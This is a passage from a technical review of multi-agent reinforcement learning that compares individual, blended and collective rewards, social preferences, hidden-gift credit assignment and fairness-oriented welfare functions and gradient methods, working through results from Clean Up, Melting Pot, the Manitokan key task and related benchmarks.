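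Guo and colleagues also trained agents with methods meant to make better use of shared information. One of these, MAPPO, which uses a shared critic, did well in Clean Up. The additive value decomposition of Sunehag and colleagues beat individual rewards in six games, but Clean Up was not one of them. A simple example shows why adding up the agents' separate values could fail here. Suppose two agents earn 10 if one cleans while the other picks, and nothing if both do the same job. Each action is then worth 5 on average whichever agent takes it, so the best additive fit values every combination at 5 and gives neither agent a reason to prefer a job. In the full game, agents can see the state of the river, which may help them divide the jobs.

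Better credit assignment may therefore close some of the gap, but only if the method can represent how one agent's work depends on another's. MAPPO's good result doesn't show whether it does, because MAPPO doesn't isolate each agent's contribution.

Results from the other games suggest that Clean Up is unusual. In the table, "best blend" means the highest return among the three intermediate ratios, which slightly favors the blends.

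| Game | Individual reward | Best blend | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, closed | 71 | 323 | 338 |
| Commons Harvest, partnership | 69 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 415 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 260 | 227 |

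Individual rewards did worst in every game. A common reward was at least as good as any blend in five games, and within 5% of the best blend in two others. A blend had a large advantage only in Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, all agents need to show the same restraint, so they can succeed without taking on different jobs.

In Gift Refinement, agents collect tokens, and a token triples when one agent gives it to another. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor results of blends in this game to a strong incentive to free-ride. But when an agent gives away a token, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, so giving should raise the giver's blended reward once q exceeds one third. Yet at q = 0.75, the return was only 342. The agents may have learned to consume their tokens immediately before they discovered that gifts were worthwhile.

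### Preferences about the distribution of reward

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use a different kind of mixture, based on what psychologists call social value orientation. It describes how a person would like rewards to be divided between themselves and others. For agent i, let r_i be its own reward and r̄ the average reward of the others. The division is expressed as an angle:

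θ = arctan(r̄ / r_i).

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others on average, and 90° if it gets nothing and they get something. Each agent has a target angle θ* and trains on

U_i = r_i − w·|θ* − θ|,

where w determines how much a departure from the target matters. Suppose an agent with a target of 45° receives 3 while the others average 1. Its angle is 18°, so it is 27° away from the target, or 0.46 radians. With w = 0.1, the value used in Clean Up, its reward falls from 3 to 2.95.

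This reward can't be converted into a team weight, because it depends on the ratio between rewards, not their size. The agent also keeps its own reward in full, even at a target of 90°. If the formula measures angles in radians, the penalty is at most 0.16 per step, so one apple makes up for at least six steps of penalties. An agent with an "altruistic" target can therefore still do well by picking apples.

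McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew a new group of five for each episode. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around an average with a standard deviation of 6° to 11°. Their second game, HarvestPatch, requires agents to limit how many apples they pick, as Commons Harvest does.

| Population | Clean Up return | Clean Up equality | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality |
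|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| Uniform, 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| Uniform, 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 | 764.1 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 | 860.9 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

In Clean Up, the mixed population with an average of 75° collected more than three times as many apples as the best uniform population and distributed them much more equally. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists had the highest return, but most of it went to a few agents.

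### Specialists in changing groups

When all agents have a target of 90°, each prefers that the others receive the apples, but somebody has to pick them. McKee and colleagues found that most agents worked for the group and satisfied their preference about the distribution, while a small number took the apples. Each agent earned its reward mainly from either satisfying that preference or collecting apples, and had little reason to learn the other job.

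Fixed roles do no harm if the group never changes, as in the experiments of Radke and colleagues, but they can leave a job undone when every episode has a new group. If 6 of the 30 agents are pickers and the rest only clean, about 30% of random groups of five will have no picker, and nobody will harvest their apples. McKee and colleagues report that the specialists kept doing their usual work even when the group's composition changed radically.

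In a mixed population, agents have different targets, so they don't all face the same choice. McKee and colleagues examined one mixed population in detail and found that agents with higher targets cleaned more. These agents were also more likely to leave for the river while apples were still in view.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from diversity itself. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population with a target of 75°, so their best mixed population differs from the uniform altruists in both its average target and its variety. A slightly less altruistic target might have been enough to produce the improvement, much as 20% self-interest was for Radke's agents. Within the mixed populations, more variation had no statistically clear effect on the typical agent's reward in Clean Up (p = 0.30 for the interaction with the average target).

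Guo and colleagues tested uniform populations in their version of Clean Up, where agents earned 51 at a target of 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. A lower target alone did not help, which gives some support to the case for diversity. However, they had chosen w to suit a target of 90°, and they did not try 75° either.

### Guilt and envy

Agents can also be averse to inequality without having a preferred division. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested two versions of this idea. Advantageous inequity aversion, which we might call guilt, reduces an agent's reward when it earns more than others. Disadvantageous inequity aversion, which is closer to envy, reduces its reward when it earns less. Guilt raised cooperation in Clean Up, and envy did not. In the standard formula from economics, an agent that is ahead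 of everyone and feels guilt with strength β receives r_i − β(r_i − r̄) = (1 − β)r_i + βr̄, where r̄ is the others' average reward. This is a blend of its own reward and the others', so it gives a picker a reason to go and clean. An agent that is behind everyone and feels envy with strength α receives (1 + α)r_i − αr̄, which puts a negative weight on the others' reward and gives a cleaner even more reason to stop.

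### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that share a reward during training may later meet agents that don't. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested this in 21 games, including Clean Up. They trained each population on a game, then placed some of its members among unfamiliar agents, using more than 80 test situations across the games. One type of unfamiliar agent in Clean Up, for example, cleaned only if others were cleaning.

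Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms with individual rewards and again with a fully shared reward (τ = 1). On average, the agents with a shared reward did worse in the tests. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on the shared reward did significantly better than random play. Agents with individual rewards failed in some Clean Up tests even when they could train on the test situation.

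In the Stag Hunt game, training with a shared reward can leave agents unprepared for strangers. With two of the algorithms, agents with a shared reward scored about as well in training as those with individual rewards, but scored close to the level of random play among strangers. They had practised only with partners who cooperated. In this version of the game, an agent that always hunts the stag gets 4 with a cooperative partner but 0 with a hare hunter, when hunting hares would have earned it 2.

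A fixed division of labour can also fail in Melting Pot's tests, which draw agents at random from the trained population, so a group may end up without a cleaner. In one kind of test, every player is a copy of the same agent. Seven copies of a specialised cleaner would keep the river clean but pick no apples, and seven copies of a specialised picker would soon have none to pick. Leibo and colleagues saw this weakness in a game about chemical reactions, where agents did well with their usual partners but poorly with copies of themselves.

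These tests compare only τ = 0 and τ = 1, so they don't show whether Clean Up's best blends would work with unfamiliar partners. The SocialJax results don't show this either, because Guo and colleagues compared blends by their returns in the group the agents trained with. Most of their games come from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which still tests agents with unfamiliar partners.

The main Melting Pot score also misses part of what a shared reward achieves, because it averages the rewards of the agents under test and ignores those of the strangers. Leibo and colleagues measured the strangers' rewards separately and found that strangers earned more, on average, alongside agents trained on a shared reward, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where those agents had not learned the task. In the other games, agents trained on a shared reward may score lower partly because they help the strangers,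 whose gains the score doesn't count.

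## One key for several doors: individual and collective reward when help goes unseen

An agent that cleans the river in Clean Up gives up apples it could have picked. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a task with a single shared key, where an agent loses nothing by helping. Nearly all the agents trained on this task still failed to learn to help.

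The Manitokan task is named after a practice of the Plains Indigenous nations of North America. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes the practice as leaving surplus goods at effigies in fixed places. People who later used the goods might never learn who had left them.

### An episode with one key

Two agents move around a four-by-four grid that contains one key and two doors, one for each agent. An agent sees only the nine squares around it. It can step forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open its own door while holding the key. A successful episode goes like this:

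1. Agent 1 finds the key and picks it up.
2. It opens its door and earns an individual reward of 0.5.
3. It drops the key, which brings no immediate reward.
4. Agent 2 finds the key. It can't tell whether agent 1 has already used it.
5. Agent 2 opens its own door and earns 0.5. Both doors are now open, so each agent also receives a collective reward of 1.

Each agent finishes with 1.5. If agent 1 had kept the key, it would have finished with 0.5 and agent 2 with nothing. An episode stops after 150 steps if either door is still closed.

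The agents train on the plain sum of the two rewards, which corresponds to τ = 0.5. The collective reward is a separate bonus, not an average of the individual rewards.

### Why agents miss a free opportunity

Once an agent has opened its door, it gains nothing by keeping the key. The rule of Durugkar and colleagues therefore gives a threshold of 0/(0 + 1) = 0, so any team weight above zero makes dropping the key worthwhile. An agent that still keeps the key is not doing so because it has an incentive to free-ride.

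The reward for dropping the key is late and uncertain. Suppose an untrained partner uses a dropped key in one episode out of twenty, and takes 50 steps to do so. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Malenfant and Richards used, dropping the key is then worth 0.05 × 0.99^50 = 0.03, compared with 0.5 for opening the door. Dropping it would be worth 0.74 with a skilled partner that succeeds 90% of the time within 20 steps, but the partner can't become skilled if it never gets the key.

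Dropping the key too early is also a mistake, because the agent may then fail to open its own door. Suppose that half of an agent's drops come too early and reduce its reward by 0.2 on average, while the other half increase it by 0.03. If the agent doesn't distinguish early drops from late ones, dropping the key appears to reduce its reward by (0.2 − 0.03)/2 = 0.085, and the agent learns to hold on to the key.

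### Nine methods that did worse than chance

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, including most of those from earlier sections:

- The additive method of Sunehag and colleagues, QMIX and QTRAN estimate a team value from the agents' separate values.
- MAVEN is a related method designed to explore more thoroughly.
- COMA and MAPPO use a shared critic.
- SAF lets agents exchange information through a shared network and choose among several policies.
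- IPPO is a version of MAPPO in which each agent learns separately.
- Plain policy-gradient agents, each with its own critic, make an action more likely if the return that follows is better than expected.

Each method had ten training runs. A run used 32 copies of the task at once, with 10,000 episodes in each copy.

After training with any of the methods, agents got both doors open less often than agents acting at random. Agents trained with the three value-decomposition methods or MAVEN stopped dropping the key and rarely opened even their own doors. Agents trained with MAPPO and SAF learned to open their doors but then almost always kept the key. COMA and plain policy-gradient agents still dropped it occasionally. IPPO agents also kept dropping it, but when one agent dropped it more often, the other dropped it less.

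Malenfant and Richards also trained single agents to find a key and open a door. Agents that learned by policy gradients managed this, but a Q-learning agent never got above 50% despite an extensive search for better settings. The value-decomposition methods are based on Q-learning, so their failure to open even one door may be due more to Q-learning's difficulty with rare rewards than to the shared key. This explanation doesn't cover MAPPO, whose agents could open their doors.

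### What changed when agents saw their own actions

Malenfant and Richards then gave the agents more information. They plot success rates but don't give the exact figures, so the last column of the table gives the highest labelled value on each graph as a rough guide to the range.

| Extra input | Plain policy-gradient agents | COMA, MAPPO and QMIX | Top label on graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below random | Below random | 6% |
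| Whether its door is open and whether it holds the key | Below random | Near zero | 5% |
| Its own last action | Far above random | Near zero | 50% |

Malenfant and Richards reason that an agent needs to know it dropped the key in order to connect the drop with the later reward. All the agents had a form of memory, but without this input they had no direct record of their own actions.

This explanation is incomplete, because an agent can already detect a drop from the information in the second row. If it held the key a moment ago and no longer does, it must have dropped it. An agent given its last action also knows which way it has just turned, which is useful when it can see only nine squares, so part of the improvement may come from better navigation. Testing an input that indicated only whether the agent had just dropped the key would separate the two explanations, but Malenfant and Richards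 don't report such a test.

Malenfant and Richards also tested longer histories. Agents that saw their last two or four actions did worse than agents that saw only the last one, while agents that saw eight or sixteen did about as well as those that saw one. When Malenfant and Richards shuffled the eight actions, success fell almost to zero, so the order matters, as it would under either explanation.

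Independent learning alone doesn't explain why some agents succeeded where multi-agent methods failed. IPPO agents also learn separately, but Malenfant and Richards say that they remained ineffective with action history. IPPO, MAPPO and SAF all limit how much a policy can change in one update, which Malenfant and Richards suspect is part of the problem.

COMA is the method most similar to the one that worked. In the published settings, both use the same policy network and learning rate, but COMA has a shared critic and a replay buffer ten times as large. Either difference might have caused COMA's training to become unstable.

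### Individual reward, collective reward or both

One control varies the reward for policy-gradient agents that see their last action. With only the individual reward (τ = 0), the agents never opened both doors in the same episode, although they became better at earning the reward for one door. With only the collective reward (τ = 1), they sometimes opened both, but much less often than with both rewards.

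Agents need both rewards in this task. The individual reward trains an agent to take the key to its door, which it must be able to do before a key from its partner is of any use. Only the collective reward gives the agent a reason to drop the key afterwards. However, the agents in the basic task received both rewards and still failed, so the blend is not enough without the extra input.

A larger collective reward might not help much either. In the example with the untrained partner, ignoring discounting, a drop earns a reward of 1 in 5% of cases, so its average value is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.22. If the designer raises the collective reward to 10, both figures grow tenfold, to 0.5 and 2.2, so an agent needs as many trials as before to tell a useful drop from a useless one. The larger reward only makes the signal stand out more from variation in the individual reward.

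Malenfant and Richards also tried rewarding agents directly for dropping the key. Agents that received 1 for their first drop after opening the door learned faster but still struggled. Penalising agents at every step for keeping the key after opening the door led them to avoid the key completely. The supplement gives the penalty as both 0.5 and 1 per step. Even at 0.5, an agent that kept the key for two steps would lose twice what it had earned from the door.

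The agents' success also depended on the same agent always moving first, as it does in the standard version. They succeeded much less often when they took turns moving first, and almost never when the program chose the first mover at random. The successful pairs may therefore have learned a convention about who takes the key first, which would help little with an unfamiliar partner.

### A correction for a partner that is learning

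Even the successful agents varied widely in how often they opened both doors. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the partner's learning, which keeps changing the value of a dropped key, and derive an extra term for the policy update. In outline:

1. They split agent i's objective into an individual part and a collective part, J_c = E[γ^T r_c], where r_c is the collective reward and T is the step at which the second door opens.
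2. After agent i has opened its door, r_c depends on what its partner j does. The usual derivation treats rewards as fixed, but they treat r_c as something that changes with agent j's policy.
3. They estimate this change by weighting the collective reward by the logarithm of the probability of agent j's final action. They assume that the two factors are independent and divide by the average logarithm. This gives a scaling factor Ψ_j = 1/E[log π_j(a_j | o_j)], where π_j is agent j's policy, a_j its final action and o_j what it observes.
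4. They add the result to the ordinary policy gradient:

∇_i J = E[Q_i ∇_i log π_i] + E[Ψ_j ∇_i ∇_j J_c].

∇_i is the rate of change with respect to agent i's policy, and Q_i is the return agent i expects after its action. The first term is the ordinary update. The second depends on how adjusting the two policies together affects the collective reward.

The scaling factor Ψ_j is larger when the partner's final action is more predictable. If agent j is equally likely to choose any of six actions, Ψ_j has a size of 0.56. If it takes one action 90% of the time and each of the others 2%, the size is 2.06.

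An agent would need access to its partner's policy to calculate this term. Malenfant and Richards therefore also tested "self-correction", in which each agent uses its own policy in place of its partner's, reasoning that the best policy is the same for both. Training still requires information about which rewards are individual and which are collective.

The derivation is better read as motivation for the method than as a proof. The collective reward is always 1 when both doors are open, and the partner's learning changes only how likely that is. Malenfant and Richards also equate the average logarithm in step 3, which is negative, with the policy's entropy, which is positive. The sign matters because reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key and lowered their success.

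### Steadier learning

Malenfant and Richards compared agents using each of the two corrections with plain policy-gradient agents and with agents that received an entropy bonus for varying their actions. Every agent received its own last action as input and trained for 26,000 episodes in each copy of the task. All four types reached fairly high success rates, on a graph whose axis is labelled up to 60%, so the corrections were not necessary for solving the task.

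The agents differed mainly in stability. The plain agents' variance was high and spiked sharply, and the entropy bonus reduced it only early in training. Self-correction lowered the variance the most, while the correction that used the partner's policy lowered it a little. Malenfant and Richards suggest that using the partner's policy adds noise to the update. The variance graph is labelled up to 0.06, equivalent to a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

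They also compared self-correction with LOLA, an earlier method in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect its partner's next update. Two versions of LOLA reached similar median success rates by the end of training but fluctuated more along the way. When only one agent in a pair used self-correction, learning was still steadier than without it, but slower and less successful than when both did.

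The self-correction term closely tracked the success rate (a correlation of 0.996). This is weak evidence that the term causes success, since the program calculates it from the collective reward, which agents receive only when they succeed. The term might work partly by increasing the weight of the collective reward in each update. Training agents without the term but with a larger collective reward would test this, but Malenfant and Richards report no such test.

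In *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, Malenfant (2026) notes that if a partner's policy stays fixed during an episode, the other agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and that each update to the partner changes this problem slightly. Malenfant then studies how long patterns of behaviour shared by most successful episodes, such as finding a key before reaching a door, last while the partner learns. Their guaranteed lifetime is inversely proportional to the partner's learning rate.

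A pattern can disappear from successful episodes faster when success is rare. If 5% of episodes succeed and the overall distribution of behaviour shifts by 0.01, the share of successful episodes containing the pattern can fall by as much as 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. This may help explain why the key task is so hard at the start, though Malenfant's experiments used other tasks.

### How much a small grid can show

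The task has two agents, a tiny map and no reason to be selfish, so a method's failure on it shows that an aligned reward doesn't guarantee cooperation. But the task is weaker evidence about what makes cooperation hard in general. Malenfant and Richards note that richer observations, more frequent rewards, better memory or explicit communication could make the problem easier. Many of their controls are in a supplement that was not necessarily peer reviewed.

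The experiments also don't establish that agents struggle because the gift is hidden. Establishing that would require a version where agents can see when their partner drops the key, with everything else unchanged. The input that helped was information about the agents' own actions, which suggests that the giver's difficulty in learning to give matters at least as much as the receiver's ignorance of the gift.

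*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies unseen help that does require the helper to give up reward. A language model can answer a question for a reward of 0.35, or forgo that reward and incur a fee to discover which option is unsafe for another agent. With a fee of 0.10, the model gives up 0.45 by helping. If help brings the pair a total reward of 1, the model gains by helping only when its share exceeds 0.45.

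Malenfant scripted the other agent's behaviour, varied the fee and the share, and collected 3,015 decisions from each model. Three of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was 0.05 below the threshold and always helped when it was 0.05 above. Changing the reward works on such a model because it can calculate from the stated payoffs whether helping is worthwhile, whereas the agents with the key had to learn this by trial and error. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where this lowered its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

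## Sharing out resources: welfare functions that protect the worst-off agent

In most of the earlier cases, the team reward was the sum or average of the agents' rewards, and training on it can leave one agent with very little. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) study this in a game called Unfair Coins, where a green agent and a red agent collect coins. On average, 15 in 16 coins are green and the rest are red. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

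The total return is highest when each agent takes only coins of its own colour. To narrow the gap between their returns, the green agent has to let the red agent take some green coins. Each green coin the red agent takes adds 1 to its own return and lowers the green agent's by 3, because the green agent misses the coin and also pays the penalty. The results for every 16 coins are as follows.

| Green coins taken by red | Green's return | Red's return | Sum | Product | Minimum |
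|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | 4.5 |

The sum is highest in the first row, the product in the second and the minimum in the third. Agents that Kim and Sycara trained on the average reward learned to collect their own colours. Their Gini coefficient was 0.47 (0 means all agents earn the same), close to the 0.44 of a 15-to-1 split.

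The red agent in this game is worse off only by chance. In a four-agent version of Clean Up, training with the average reward led one agent to spend most of its time cleaning the river while another took most of the apples.

### Weights that depend on rank

Generalized Gini welfare lies between the sum and the minimum. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and adds them up with weights that fall at each step:

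W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0.

With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 applied from the lowest return to the highest, returns of 10, 2 and 6 give a welfare of 2/2 + 6/4 + 10/8 = 3.75. If 1 unit moves from the richest agent to the poorest, the sorted returns become 3, 6 and 9, and welfare rises to 4.125. Welfare would rise as long as more than a quarter of the unit reached the poorest agent. Unlike the minimum, this function also increases when the other agents gain. For example, raising the top return from 10 to 14 adds 0.5.

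*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) calls a welfare function fair if it rises after any such transfer from a richer to a poorer party, rises when somebody gains and nobody loses, and does not depend on how the parties are numbered. Generalized Gini welfare meets all three conditions. It would become the sum of the returns if the weights were equal, and the minimum if all the weight were on the lowest return.

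A function can meet these conditions and still leave an unequal outcome unchanged. In Unfair Coins with weights of 1/2 and 1/4, giving up a green coin adds 0.5 for the red agent and subtracts 0.75 for the green one, so the 15-to-1 split remains best. Sharing becomes worthwhile only if the weight on the lower return is more than three times the other weight.

Zimmer and colleagues apply the welfare function to the users of a system, who need not be the agents. This makes sense because a delivery company, for example, has little reason to equalise how many parcels each robot carries, but it may care about the customer who always waits longest.

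### What a concave welfare function does to learning

Many training methods adjust a policy along a gradient, the direction in which small changes raise an objective fastest. Write J_k for the expected return of agent k and W(J₁, …, Jₙ) for welfare. By the chain rule, the gradient of welfare is

∇W = (∂W/∂J₁)∇J₁ + … + (∂W/∂Jₙ)∇Jₙ.

Each agent's own gradient is therefore weighted by how much welfare rises with that agent's return. The product is easiest to handle as the equivalent sum of logarithms, log J₁ + log J₂. The derivative of log J is 1/J, so agents with returns of 10 and 2 get weights of 0.1 and 0.5.

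| Welfare function | Weight at return 10 | Weight at return 2 | Loss to the richer agent that a gain of 1 for the poorer one justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | Up to 1 |
| Generalized Gini (1/2, 1/4) | 0.25 | 0.5 | Up to 2 |
| Log of product | 0.1 | 0.5 | Up to 5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | Any |

These figures hold for small changes. With the product, the weights move closer together as the returns do, and are equal when both returns are 6. In Unfair Coins, the product is highest at returns of 9 and 3 because the weights there are 1/9 and 1/3, and this 3-to-1 ratio matches the trade-off in sharing another coin, where the better-off agent loses three times what the other gains.

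All the functions in the table are concave, so the welfare of the average of two outcomes is at least the average of their welfares.

### Why a fixed reward for each step is not enough

Giving every agent the smallest of their rewards at each step doesn't maximise the smallest return. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) gives the example of two players who go out together every evening. Whoever leads picks their favourite entertainment and gets a reward of 2, while the follower gets 1. Over ten evenings, the players get 15 each if they take turns leading, and 20 and 10 if one of them always leads. But the smaller reward is 1 every evening whoever leads, so giving both players that reward gives them no reason to alternate.

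How much a step adds to fairness depends on what everyone has already received. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two users who have received 10 and 0. One action would give nothing to the first user and 10 to the second, and the other would give 5 to each. If welfare puts a weight of 0.8 on the lower total and 0.2 on the higher, the first action leads to totals of 10 and 10 and a welfare of 10, while the second leads to 15 and 5 and a welfare of 7. If neither user had received anything yet, the second action would be better, with a welfare of 5 against 2. No reward that depends only on the current situation and action can favour the right action in both cases.

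Adding past rewards to what the agent observes solves this problem. The program can then reward the agent with the increase in welfare at each step, which in the example is 8 for the first action and 5 for the second, because welfare before the choice was 2. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total change in welfare over the episode. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also use past rewards. In their method, a separate learning agent, the mediator, chooses who leads and can let a player who has led fairly lead again.

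Siddique and colleagues tested the idea with a single agent serving several objectives, such as protecting both sea otters and the abalones they eat. They trained one version on generalized Gini welfare without past rewards, one with them, and one that also chose its actions at random with learned probabilities. Including past rewards raised welfare in the conservation task, and choosing actions at random raised it further. All three versions scored higher on welfare than earlier multi-objective methods in this task and two others, gathering resources and advertising seven products. This is partly to be expected because the earlier methods were not trained to maximise that score. Credit assignment was not tested, since there was only one agent.

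Random choice can help by evening out expected returns. Suppose an indivisible prize worth 10 must go to one of two agents. A coin toss gives each an expected return of 5, so the product of expected returns is 25. But in every episode one agent gets 10 and the other gets 0, so the product of their actual returns is 0. If each agent instead received a certain 4, the product would be 16 by either calculation. A designer who maximizes the product of expected returns would therefore choose the coin toss, while one who maximizes the product within each episode would choose the certain 4.

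Zimmer and colleagues maximise the welfare of expected returns. This objective suits a junction where the same drivers wait every day and bad luck evens out. It suits a single allocation of a scarce medicine less well, although a lottery may still be the fairest way to decide who gets it. Rewarding agents with the increase in welfare at each step, as described above, instead maximises the average welfare of individual episodes.

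Fixed weights can't reliably produce a fair policy for expected returns either. In the prize example, the best policy gives each agent an expected return of 5, and at those returns the agents have equal weights. But if equal weights are fixed in advance, every way of assigning the prize is worth 10, including always giving it to the same agent. The weights therefore have to respond to the returns during training.

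### A selfish network that advises a fair one

Every agent trained on the same welfare function has the same goal, so free-riding by incentive disappears as it does at τ = 1, but the credit assignment problem remains. Zimmer and colleagues address it by giving each agent two networks, in a method they call SOTO:

1. A self-oriented policy learns to raise the return of the agent's own users.
2. A team-oriented policy learns to raise welfare. It receives the action probabilities that the self-oriented policy recommends, the agent's observation and the estimated returns of its neighbours. If the agent is worse off than its neighbours, it can simply follow the selfish recommendation.
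3. Each agent estimates how much better its own users did than expected and sends this estimate to the others. The program weights the estimates by the welfare gradient and uses their total to train the team-oriented policy.
4. At first, agents act on their self-oriented policies. The probability of doing so falls steadily and reaches zero halfway through training.

IRAT, the method from the football experiment, also paired an individual policy with a team policy, but its team policy did not take the individual policy's recommendation as input.

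The main competing method was FEN, which Jiang and Lu published in 2019. Its agents estimate the group's average return by exchanging messages with randomly chosen others. Each agent has a controller that switches between a selfish sub-policy and several alternatives to keep the agent's return close to the average. FEN measures fairness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean. This measure is 0 whenever all agents get the same return, whether that return is 100 or 1.

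Zimmer and colleagues saw the consequences in several tasks. When some FEN agents chose a bad sub-policy, the average fell, and the others then appeared to do worse on purpose to stay close to it. In a traffic simulation, FEN had the longest total waiting time of all the methods.

The table shows results for Job Scheduling, where four agents share one resource. A perfectly equal and efficient split would give each agent 0.25. In the upper rows, agents can exchange information with all other agents during training, while in the lower rows, SOTO agents can exchange it only with agents one square away.

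| Method | Resource use | Coefficient of variation | Lowest return | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| FEN, told the true average | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| One network, Gini welfare | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SOTO, Gini welfare | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| FEN, estimated average | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| SOTO, Gini welfare, neighbours only | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
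| SOTO, α = 0.9, neighbours only | 0.94 | 1.61 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

When all agents could exchange information, Gini welfare raised the lowest return from 0 to 0.20 but reduced use of the resource by 9%. The second network didn't help in this easy task. When agents could exchange information only with their neighbours, SOTO largely failed to protect the worst-off agent, because an agent can't make room for another whose return it doesn't know. The version with α = 0.9 (nearly the product) was almost as unequal as agents with individual rewards. FEN was more equal in this setting, but Zimmer and colleagues let its agents send messages beyond their neighbours.

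SOTO's second network was more useful in Matthew Effect, where ten agents collect resources and become larger and faster with each one, so early leads grow. SOTO had higher total income and more equal returns than a single network trained on the same welfare function. With Gini welfare, it also beat FEN on both measures. When Zimmer and colleagues trained a single network first on its own return and then on welfare, it lost much of what it had learned.

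In another version of the game, only two of the agents could collect one of the resources. FEN held those two back to the level of the others, which helped no one because the others couldn't use that resource. SOTO with α = 0.9 let the two agents collect a large amount.

Fairness didn't reduce efficiency in the traffic task. On a grid of nine junctions, SOTO with Gini welfare had the shortest total waiting time, ahead of Weighted QMIX, which maximises the team's total reward. But the two methods learn in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the welfare function. Training SOTO's networks to maximise total reward would have isolated it.

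Zimmer and colleagues prove that their updates come within some error of the best possible welfare. Part of this error comes from ignoring how one agent's action affects the others' returns. When agents depend on each other, which is when sharing matters most, they acknowledge that this effect is not negligible.

### Combining gradients: AgA

Some methods leave the rewards alone and combine the gradients of the individual and collective objectives. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, propose altruistic gradient adjustment, or AgA. They work with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and move each policy against the direction

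g = g_c + λ(g_own + H_c g_c).

Here g_c is the gradient of the collective loss, g_own consists of each agent's gradient of its own loss, and H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss. The product H_c g_c points towards places where the collective loss is steeper, so moving against it leads towards places where the loss is flat. A flat place may be a low point of the loss, where learning should end, or a peak, which it should leave. The program therefore sets the sign of λ at each update. Writing h for H_c g_c, it gives λ the same sign as

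(g_c · h)(g_own · h + h · h).

Li and colleagues prove that near a flat place, this choice turns the update towards low points and away from peaks. However, the method does not always respect individual interests, because when λ is negative, the term λg_own pushes each agent to increase its own loss. This term was substantial in the larger experiments, where λ had a magnitude of 100.

The first test was a public goods game for two players who can earn at most 3 in total. Within 100 steps, players following their own gradients reached a total of 2.32, those following the collective gradient 2.81, and those using AgA 2.90. The collective objective already makes full contribution the best choice, so AgA's advantage here comes from how the players learn rather than from better incentives. AgA needed 1,389 steps over 50 runs, compared with 3,252 for the collective gradient, but each AgA step took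 2.6 times as long, so the collective gradient finished slightly sooner (910 milliseconds against 1,035).

In Clean Up with five agents, AgA's average total reward was 105, about 56% above the next best method, which added group welfare to each agent's reward. AgA's equality score (1 minus the Gini coefficient) was 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual rewards. In a StarCraft battle where each of ten units earned reward for the damage it dealt and lost reward for dying, AgA won 93% of the time. These experiments used three training runs per method.

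Li and colleagues added a term for equal distribution to AgA's collective loss, so the equality result in Clean Up may come from this fairer objective rather than from the gradient rule.

### Resolving conflicts between gradients

Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, changes the update only when an agent's own gradient conflicts with the team's. Both gradients now point towards higher returns, and the team's return is the average over all agents. For each agent, the program does the following:

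1. It calculates the two gradients, g_own and g_team, and checks whether their inner product is negative. If so, following one would lower the other objective.
2. If there is no conflict, it uses the blend (1 − β)g_own + βg_team. Because the team's return is an average, β is the team weight τ.
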